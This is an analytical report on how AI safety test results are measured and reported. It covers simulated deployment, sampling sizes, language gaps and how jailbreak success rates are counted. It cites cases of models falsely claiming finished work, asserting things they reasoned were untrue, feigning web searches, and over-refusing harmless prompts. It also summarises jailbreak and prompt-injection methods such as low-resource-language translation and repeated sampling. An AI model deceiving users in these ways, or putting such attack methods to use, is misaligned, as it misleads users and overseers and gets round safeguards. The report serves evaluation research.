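GPT-5.4 failed about 330 times as often on the difficult harassment prompts as it did in real use. No single conversion factor would work for the other rows. On the difficult prompts, the failure rate was much higher for violence than for sexual content, but in real use sexual content failures were eight times as common as violence failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both passed every difficult extremism prompt, but the failure rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The 0.8 figure is based on only about two cases, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

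Williams and colleagues tried converting the difficult-prompt scores into real-world rates by fitting a separate curve for each kind of content to data from three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curve predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. The curve was closer for harassment, but the simulation was closer for six of the nine kinds of content.

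Simulation was also better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% on those prompts, so they showed no change. Without extremism, the gap is much smaller, with simulation correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

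Building a test from old failures can also favour the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 100 of the same 10,000 ordinary requests, with 40 failures in common. On a test built from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails 100% of the requests and the new model 40%, although they are equally safe on ordinary requests. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as earlier ones on most of the Production Benchmarks, so there is no sign of a large advantage of this kind. The tester can avoid the problem by adding requests the new model failed on, or by choosing difficult requests without looking at any model's answers.

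Difficult prompts are still necessary because ordinary traffic contains too few examples of rare harms. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who wants to know how a model responds to someone planning an attack has to write or collect requests from that kind of user.

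Tests with difficult prompts support claims about how models compare under pressure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. This comparison is an appropriate use of difficult prompts, but the overview gives no rates, so readers can't tell from it how large the improvement is.

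Simulation has its own errors. In one kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, though it gave the better estimate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

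The forecast also covers only part of the product's use. OpenAI simulated only Sol, and only in ChatGPT, so the 8.6 doesn't cover businesses that build on the model through its programming interface. The forecast leaves out conversations with images or other media, and users who don't share their data. In their own study, Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations with file attachments. People with something to hide may be more likely to use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing, so the missing conversations could have a higher failure rate than the rest.

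The sampling dates can also affect the measured rate. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A developer that samples a month with unusually little misbehaviour could therefore report an improvement that has little to do with the new model.

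Outside testers can't use OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to check a claim that a rate has fallen by a third.

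### The list of harms

A test that covers a fixed list of harms produces no rate for a harm that its designers left out. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not yet tracking it. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour in simulated conversations would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

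The list of harms tested also affects which problems seem important. OpenAI's difficult prompts in this study covered nine kinds of forbidden content. The most common of these in real use of GPT-5.4 was sexual content, at 110.2 cases per 100,000 turns. But in 322.3 turns per 100,000, the model presented information as true after indicating otherwise in its reasoning, and in 259.1 it claimed to have completed work that it had not. These failures are usually less serious than helping an extremist, so adding all the rates together would mean little, but a report limited to forbidden content would leave out the failures that users meet most often.

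Some lists of test prompts are too broad and include requests that a model could acceptably answer. In a well-known comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of conduct that AI providers' policies restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering many of these prompts would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Examples include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts counted as successes without any jailbreak, and in some categories the rate was at least 80%.

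Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed each of the ten prompts on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, and that seven others were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as help build a system for political lobbying, without giving it enough detail to do the work.

Suppose a model refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine prompts. The published attack success rate would be 90%. It would be 88% (7 of 8) without the two harmless prompts, and 0% if only the clear violation counted. This example is plausible because Llama 3 refused the clear violation in the answers the researchers inspected.

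For a larger set, let h be the share of harmless prompts and v the share of truly harmful prompts that the model answers. If the model answers all the harmless ones, the published rate is:

h + (1 − h)v

If a quarter of the prompts behind a published rate of 31% were harmless and the model answered all of them, the rate on the harmful prompts would be only 8%. Harmless prompts can also reverse a comparison between models, because a model that refuses too many reasonable requests will appear safer. A tester who removes harmless prompts should report how many were removed and give the rate with and without them, since "harmless" is a judgement that can be applied too broadly.

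Even if a test set contains no harmless prompts, its failure rates don't show which kind of harm a model handles worst, because the prompts for one kind may be harder than those for another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. GPT-5.4's higher failure rate on violence than on sexual content may only mean that OpenAI collected harder violence prompts. Rates from real use avoid this problem when the question is how often each failure happens, but they don't show how easily an attacker could cause it.

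### What audit sampling adds

Auditors also draw conclusions about a large population from a small sample. Under the UK regulator FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), they must obtain evidence that the population is complete before relying on a sample from it. A sample of a company's records can't show what is missing from them, so under the US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, auditors should look for omissions in a different source. For example, they can sample later payments to find unrecorded purchases.

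For a figure about ChatGPT, the population might be every conversation turn in a month, and the sampling frame is the set of logs the tester can use. The tester can check how complete the frame is by comparing its number of turns with the total the product handled, and by listing the size of each excluded group. The tester needs another source, such as user complaints, to look for harms missing from the list of harms to test.

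The next step is to divide the population into strata, which are groups of similar items. Under the FRC standard, auditors can apply a result from one stratum only to that stratum. For AI, the strata might be products, kinds of harm, languages or levels of risk. A result from text conversations in ChatGPT is not direct evidence about images or coding agents.

Testers can also use strata to relate results on difficult prompts to ordinary traffic, if they know how common each group is. If requests like OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts made up 0.3% of traffic and GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of them, they would produce 63 failures per 100,000 turns, which is roughly the entire failure rate in real use. If they made up 0.03%, they would produce about 6. Williams and colleagues suggest using this method for rare harms by sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their true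 share of traffic.

Auditors set a tolerable rate, the highest error rate they could accept without changing their plans. OpenAI's forecast for forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. OpenAI wrote that this met its safety bar, but did not say what rate would have failed.

If testers can't examine everything, they should set a lower tolerable failure rate for the part they do examine. The PCAOB tells auditors to accept less error in the sampled part of an account when the rest might also contain errors. Suppose a developer will tolerate 100 failures per 100,000 turns overall, but can't test a fifth of its traffic and thinks the failure rate there could be three times as high as in the rest. The tested part could then have at most 71 failures per 100,000 turns, because 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 213 is about 100.

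The tolerable rate determines the sample size, by the same calculation as for Apollo Research's 20,000 runs. For instance, 59 random cases without a failure support the claim "below 5%" at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Lower limits need far more cases:

| Tolerable failure rate | Random cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

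PCAOB gives almost the same example. If the tolerable error rate is 5%, finding no errors in 60 items can support the conclusion that the true rate is within that limit, but finding two or more may not. Two errors in 60 is a rate of 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer errors about 42% of the time. Population size hardly matters unless the population is very small, so a company with a billion conversations doesn't need a larger sample than one with a million.

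The number of test cases needed depends on how many separate claims the tester wants to make. If a model has no failures in 600 random cases, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 0.5%. If those cases are split equally among 20 kinds of harm, each kind has only 30 cases, and the upper limit for each is nearly 10%. A model that failed on 9% of extremism requests would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 30. To support a claim of "below 1%" for every kind of harm, the tester would need 299 cases of each, or 5,980 in total, with no failures.

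Before looking at GPT-5.4's real-world results, Williams and colleagues calculated that with about 700,000 conversations they could expect to detect any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least 3 per 100,000 turns. They found none. The calculation assumes that the automated search detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one successful detection of calculator hacking isn't enough to establish that.

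All these limits depend on random sampling, but testers can't randomly sample attacks because nobody has a list of every possible jailbreak. Attackers also repeat whatever succeeds, so 59 failed attempts don't show that fewer than 5% of future attempts will work. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors examine every item that could by itself be large enough to distort the accounts, rather than a sample of them. A tester could similarly run every known jailbreak against each of the most dangerous requests and publish the number that succeeded, without turning it into a rate for ordinary use.

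## Choosing the languages

An average over languages can hide a large change in some of them. Google DeepMind reported that, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, safety violations rose 5.4 points on its multilingual test and fell 0.4 points on its text test. The company does not list the languages in either test, but the separate multilingual row suggests that the text test is mostly in English.

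Without that row, readers would have seen slightly fewer violations for text and no change for images, and would probably have concluded that the new model was at least as safe as the old one. A combined score could have given the same impression, because the overall violation rate would have fallen if multilingual prompts had made up less than about 7% of the total (0.93 × (−0.4) + 0.07 × 5.4 is roughly zero).

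Google DeepMind did publish the row, and wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". Readers can't judge whether "slightly" is accurate, because the card omits sample sizes and base rates. Suppose the rate rose from 10% to 15.4%. If each model answered 200 prompts, the margin of error on the change would be about 6.5 points, and the rise could be chance. With 2,000 prompts each, the margin would be about 2.1 points and the rise would be clear. Readers also can't tell which languages account for the change. In a test of ten equally weighted languages, a 5.4-point rise could mean that every language got 5.4 points worse or that only one did, by 54 points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* had reported a change of only about 0.1 points on each of the same two measures.

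### What developers disclose about languages

Anthropic names the seven languages it used in its main single-prompt tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. On the programming interface, the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful prompts and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. Both figures pool all seven languages, and the tables don't break down the rates or the number of prompts by language. If the harmful prompts were split equally among the languages, the 3.66% failure rate could be the same in every language, or it could be 25.6% in one and zero in the other six.

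Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. All seven tested languages have very large numbers of speakers and plenty of written text, so the results are little evidence of how Claude performs in Swahili or Javanese. Anthropic does not name any languages in its description of the tests that use longer conversations.

OpenAI discloses less in the corresponding parts of the GPT-6 Astra card. The sections on difficult prompts and jailbreaks don't name any languages or split the results by language. OpenAI may have tested many languages, but a reader can't tell whether Astra's high reported refusal rates on jailbreaks apply to languages other than English.

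MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, runs a set of public safety tests called AILuminate. It publishes separate results for English and French, and has an early Chinese version. Systems are graded from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means a system poses no more risk than a reference group of available models, so the grades don't give readers a failure rate to compare between languages. The jailbreak tests are in English only, as MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* shows, although an attacker can use any language the model understands.

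### Has the gap closed?

In 2023, Yong and colleagues showed that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for training models, could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). More recent studies show that the safety gap between English and these languages has nearly disappeared in some models and remains large in others. Some models are now less safe in English.

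National AI safety institutes and other government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, and results in other languages were within roughly 10–15% of those in English. Results were worst for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, results in English were worse than those in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

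The institutes had only partial translations for some languages and may have left those languages out of the headline figures. The team testing Cantonese used prompts on private information and intellectual property. It found the models' safety reasonably good but did not test jailbreaks, the category in which the models did worst in most of the other languages.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Each of these five had between five and eight unsafe responses, too few to rank the languages.

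For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 work. But 22 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 of the Grok ones, which together gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The 61 configurations are 16 models run with different sampling settings, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, this time including eight GPT ones.

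An English-only test can also put models in the wrong order. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful requests from a standard test called HarmBench into templates and translated them. They also made localised versions that refer to groups, events or institutions from the relevant culture. These are the shares of prompts that drew unsafe answers from five models, averaged over up to 60 languages, with the share of harmless prompts that each model refused:

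| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

In English, Olmo looks perfectly safe and Llama looks the worst of the five, but after translation Olmo fails more than twice as often as Llama. The templates also changed some of the wording, so translation may not explain the whole difference. Qwen and GPT-OSS have almost no gap between English and translation, but GPT-OSS also refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. That refusal rate may be too high, because human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

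The quality of the attack also affects the measured success rate. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested commercial models through long conversations in languages including Afrikaans and isiZulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time and human attackers 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increase to better translation, although people may also have been better at adapting to the model's replies. The gain was 20 points in Afrikaans and 1 point in Kiswahili. A tester who relies on machine translation may therefore underestimate the risk much more in some languages than in others.

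### Answers that make no sense

A model can appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on the model Aya 101 was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes the low rate to Aya's poor comprehension of Yoruba, which scored only 0.28 out of 1, rather than to better safeguards. Attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded more often in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

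A model's failure to understand the language doesn't explain every such result. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the Grok responses showed a failure to understand, too few to account for the higher failure rate in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately and found that, in languages with less training text, models refused fewer harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This suggests that the safeguards themselves were weaker.

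Excluding invalid answers can change the unsafe rate substantially. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports grades for a Llama 3 model's answers to jailbreak prompts. In Swahili, GPT-4o graded 88 answers as safe, 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% of all 311 answers but 59% of the 217 valid ones. English had no invalid answers, so its rate is the same either way. A developer could therefore apply one rule to every language and change the rate in only some of them.

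Researchers sometimes have a good reason to remove prompts that a model can attempt in some languages but not others. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left out requests for song lyrics because Llama could reproduce English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting these failures as safe behaviour would have made the model look safer only because its Yoruba was poor.

Translators can also change what a prompt asks. Zhang and colleagues found "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car" in one widely used test. A grader working from the English label could count a harmless answer to the second question as unsafe. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible.

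### Graders in different languages

Most large tests use a language model as the grader, and the grader may itself be weaker in some languages. In the institutes' exercise, the model grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, it disagreed on 5% or less. The grader often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues used the human judgements for their published rates. If they had relied on the grader alone, its errors in Japanese could have been as large as the gap they were trying to measure.

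Uneven grading can also make equal failure rates look different. If a model fails on 10% of requests in both English and Japanese, but the grader catches 95% of the failures in English and 70% in Japanese, the published rates would be 9.5% and 7%. The model would look safer in Japanese only because the grader missed more failures there.

High agreement between graders doesn't rule this out. Two graders that each marked a random 95% of answers as safe would agree about 90% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this kind of inflated agreement in several languages. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader with human reviewers and report a kappa of about 0.96 in English and 0.80 to 0.83 over all ten languages.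 In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, the figure was about 0.64. The two studies used different graders and categories, so the gap isn't purely an effect of language.

Researchers don't always check the grader in the languages they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that took its reliability figure from an English test and another that gave a single figure for two languages combined. Neuwinger and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard to grade answers in 60 languages. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports a test of general knowledge in 14 languages and notes that this does not directly measure how well the model classifies content.

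### Four figures from the same results

Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in each of nine languages and on 20% in a tenth. The same results support four different figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | (9 × 1% + 20%) ÷ 10 | How often does the model fail if every language counts equally? |
| 1.0% | Average without the tenth language | How often does it fail in the other nine? |
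| 1.1% | 99.5% × 1% + 0.5% × 20% | How often does it fail overall if the tenth language makes up 0.5% of traffic? |
| 20% | Highest rate among the ten | How often does an attack succeed if the attacker can choose the language? |

The traffic-weighted average is right for estimating the total number of failures if the test prompts resemble real requests. But it gives almost no weight to speakers of the tenth language, who face the 20% rate. Their language may have little traffic partly because the product works badly in it. For jailbreaks, the 20% rate matters most, since an attacker can translate a request into that language with free software.

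Comparing English with an average that includes English also makes the gap look smaller. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) gave models equal numbers of prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a safety score of 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages, where 1 means it refused every harmful request. The other three languages must therefore have averaged about 0.49, so the gap between English and the rest is about 0.16, not 0.12.

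### A row for every language

A developer can let readers answer all these questions by listing its supported and tested languages side by side, with a count and a rate for each. The list should include supported languages that it did not test. For example:

| Language | Supported | Prompts tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | Yes | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Tenth language | Yes | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
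| Eleventh language | Yes | 0 | – | Not tested |

Readers could then calculate whichever average they need, though they would also need each language's share of traffic to estimate the overall rate in use. The developer should also report the number of invalid answers and how closely the grader agreed with native speakers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) supports much of this rule. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For tests of dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber abilities, it recommends reporting results for each language instead of a single aggregate score, and checking the grader separately in each language. It accepts that no developer can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth, and suggests several levels of coverage, with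 a broader range of languages for jailbreaks.

Cost is a reasonable objection to testing more languages, because each one needs enough prompts to support its own rate and native speakers to check the grading. It is a weak reason not to split existing results by language. Anthropic, for instance, could publish separate rates for its seven languages without running another test. Showing which language is weakest might help attackers, though they can already find out by trying the same request in several languages. A developer worried about this could fix the weakness before publishing that language's rate.

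## Choosing the unit that jailbreak rates are divided by

An attacker whose request is refused can ask again. Commercial models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. A tester could report a success rate of 10% per attempt, or 100% for that request because the attacker got the forbidden answer.

### Attempts, goals and attackers

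An attempt is one try at making a model misbehave. A harmful goal is what the attacker wants, such as instructions for a particular crime, and a tester may allow many attempts at each goal. In tests of AI agents, the goal is usually part of a scenario, which is a simulated job with its own files and tools. A tester can also count conversations, which may contain several attempts, or attackers, who may pursue several goals.

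Suppose 20 attackers each hold one conversation about each of 10 goals and make five attempts in each conversation, for a total of 200 conversations and 1,000 attempts. Twelve attempts succeed, spread across nine conversations, four attackers and three goals. The success rate is 1.2% per attempt, 4.5% per conversation, 20% per attacker and 30% per goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, but jailbreak studies use it to mean the share of goals that attackers achieved. The meaning of "attempt" also varies. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, an attempt is one prompt in the fixed jailbreak test, while in the multi-turn test an attacker can question the model, read its answers and change strategy.

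For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. If each message had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, 18% of conversations with 20 model messages would contain at least one violation.

### Success within k attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is one minus the probability that they all fail:

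1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. OpenAI calls the number of attempts the attacker budget. A tester can raise a published rate by increasing this budget, without finding a better attack.

The formula describes a single goal, but a test usually contains many goals, and some are easier to achieve than others. These three tests of 100 goals all have a success rate of 1% per attempt:

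| Test | Goals achieved within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at every goal succeed 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Attempts at ten goals succeed 10% of the time, and attempts at the others never do | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Attempts at one goal always succeed, and attempts at the others never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A reader who has only the average per attempt can still calculate limits for the share of goals achieved. If p is the average and S is the share of goals with at least one success in k independent attempts, then:

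p ≤ S ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The share is lowest when attempts at each goal either always succeed or always fail, and highest when every goal is equally easy. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could push the share above this upper limit, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than an average fresh attempt.

Published results show how far apart these limits can be. The technology news site VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic tested the model with indirect prompt injections while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%. The other rows in this table come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and all the Claude results are without additional safeguards:

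| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected share of scenarios broken if all were equally easy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Mythos 5, web browsing | 29.7% | 10 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attack set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 200 | 59% | 20% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

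The actual share is well below the equal-difficulty figure in every row. In the last row, attackers made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and all of the roughly 15 successes occurred in one scenario, where the success rate per attempt was about 7.5%. The average rate across all scenarios was 14 times lower than that, yet using it to estimate how many scenarios attackers could break would have greatly exaggerated the number.

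Attacks can differ in success rate as much as goals do. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks on an application running GPT-4o and repeated each one 50 times. Many almost never worked, while others worked fairly often.

An average over attacks doesn't show how reliable the best ones are. Imagine two large collections of attacks, one in which every attack works 1% of the time and another in which 1% of the attacks always work. Somebody who tries 100 random attacks from either collection has about a 63% chance that at least one works. But a successful attack from the second collection will keep working, including for anyone else who gets a copy.

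### 392 tries against one

The clearest example of mismatched budgets in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The team that developed one method, Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG, an established rival.

For Generation Exploitation, the team collected 392 answers to each harmful prompt, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the attempt counted as a success if a second model judged that answer harmful. For GCG, the team collected one answer per prompt. With 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed 98% of the time.

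Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these rates aren't enough to show it. By the limits above, a method that succeeds on 31% of single attempts could succeed anywhere from 31% to almost 100% of the time over 392 independent attempts, a range that includes 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would be to try 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that GCG produces as it runs, and count the prompt as a success if any of them works.

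Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two Llama 2 models and the same 100 prompts, this time collecting 49 answers to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the output became more random.

Differences between prompts explain how the second rate could rise while the first stayed flat. With more randomness, the chance of success fell for many prompts but rose from almost zero to a small positive number for others. Over 49 attempts, even a small chance often produces at least one success. The original team had concluded that certain settings make a model more vulnerable, but for a single attempt most of them made little difference.

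The same problem affects the large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, whose prompt set also contained some harmless requests. They tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per prompt but sent each prompt without a jailbreak only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of these plain prompts succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once.

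The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had a rate of 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. Much of these methods' apparent effectiveness could therefore have come from repetition. The 0.83 warrants caution because the two teams used different judges, and because Chouldechova and colleagues ran the model at a temperature (a randomness setting) of 2.0, twice the highest value in the original Generation Exploitation study. Few ordinary users would choose that setting. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works within 50 tries should show that it beats 50 tries of the plain prompt.

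Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct a mismatch unless the researchers have logged every attempt.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

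Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues instead divide by user sessions, which gives an overall rate of 12.7%. They also report that attackers made every model misbehave in every targeted way, a rate of 100%. All three figures describe the same month of attacks.

The 100% figure depends heavily on the number of attempts, which averaged about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario. With that many attempts, attackers would have had a 99% chance of at least one success even if each attempt had only a 1 in 400 chance of succeeding. The 12.7% figure depends on the mix of attacks. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%, so a larger share of injections would have raised the overall rate even against the same models.

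Zou and colleagues next built a test from attacks that had worked in the competition and ran it on 19 models. One attempt elicited 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts elicited nearly all of them on most models. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the researchers had selected successful attacks. They are also out of date for some newer models. Anthropic stopped reporting the test in 2026 because its Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.

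In a later Gray Swan competition, 464 people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the overall success rate is 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. The rates differ largely because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they held back attacks that had failed.

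Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts and found rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke every model at least once, so the share of models broken is 100% and doesn't show this 17-fold difference. With an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, even a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been broken. Attackers never succeeded against some combinations of model and scenario, so a table of results for each combination would be more informative than a count of broken models.

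A rate per attacker also depends on who takes part, and would be lower in a contest open to beginners than in one limited to experts. The participants averaged 19 successes each, but a few skilled attackers had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, not as the frequency of attacks in real life. Participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger, and real attackers seldom have this information. The bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several turns, which the contest didn't allow.

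### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic use several units, sometimes within the same card:

| Test | Published unit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak prompts (Astra) | Share of attacks that the model refuses |
| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks (GPT-5.6 and Astra) | Worst case: the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts |
| OpenAI, automated prompt injection (GPT-5.6 and Astra) | Average per attempt |
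| Gray Swan's prompt injection test (Astra and Opus 5) | Success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Anthropic, automated prompt injection (Opus 5) | Average per attempt, and scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
| Anthropic, browser prompt injection (Opus 5) | Average per attempt, and scenarios broken within 10 attempts |
| Anthropic, malicious requests to its coding agent (Opus 5) | Average refusal rate over 10 runs of each prompt |

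OpenAI's worst-case rate measures how often all n attempts to break a model fail, so it suits jailbreaks better than an average does. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that these results were "directional rather than definitive" and that they vary more at high attempt budgets, where one grader mistake can turn a pass into a failure.

OpenAI reports that the defending model's average success rate against prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a large improvement, since the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But the average isn't enough to calculate what share of scenarios a persistent attacker could break in 100 attempts. For Astra, that share could be anywhere between 0.21% and 19%, assuming the attempts are independent.

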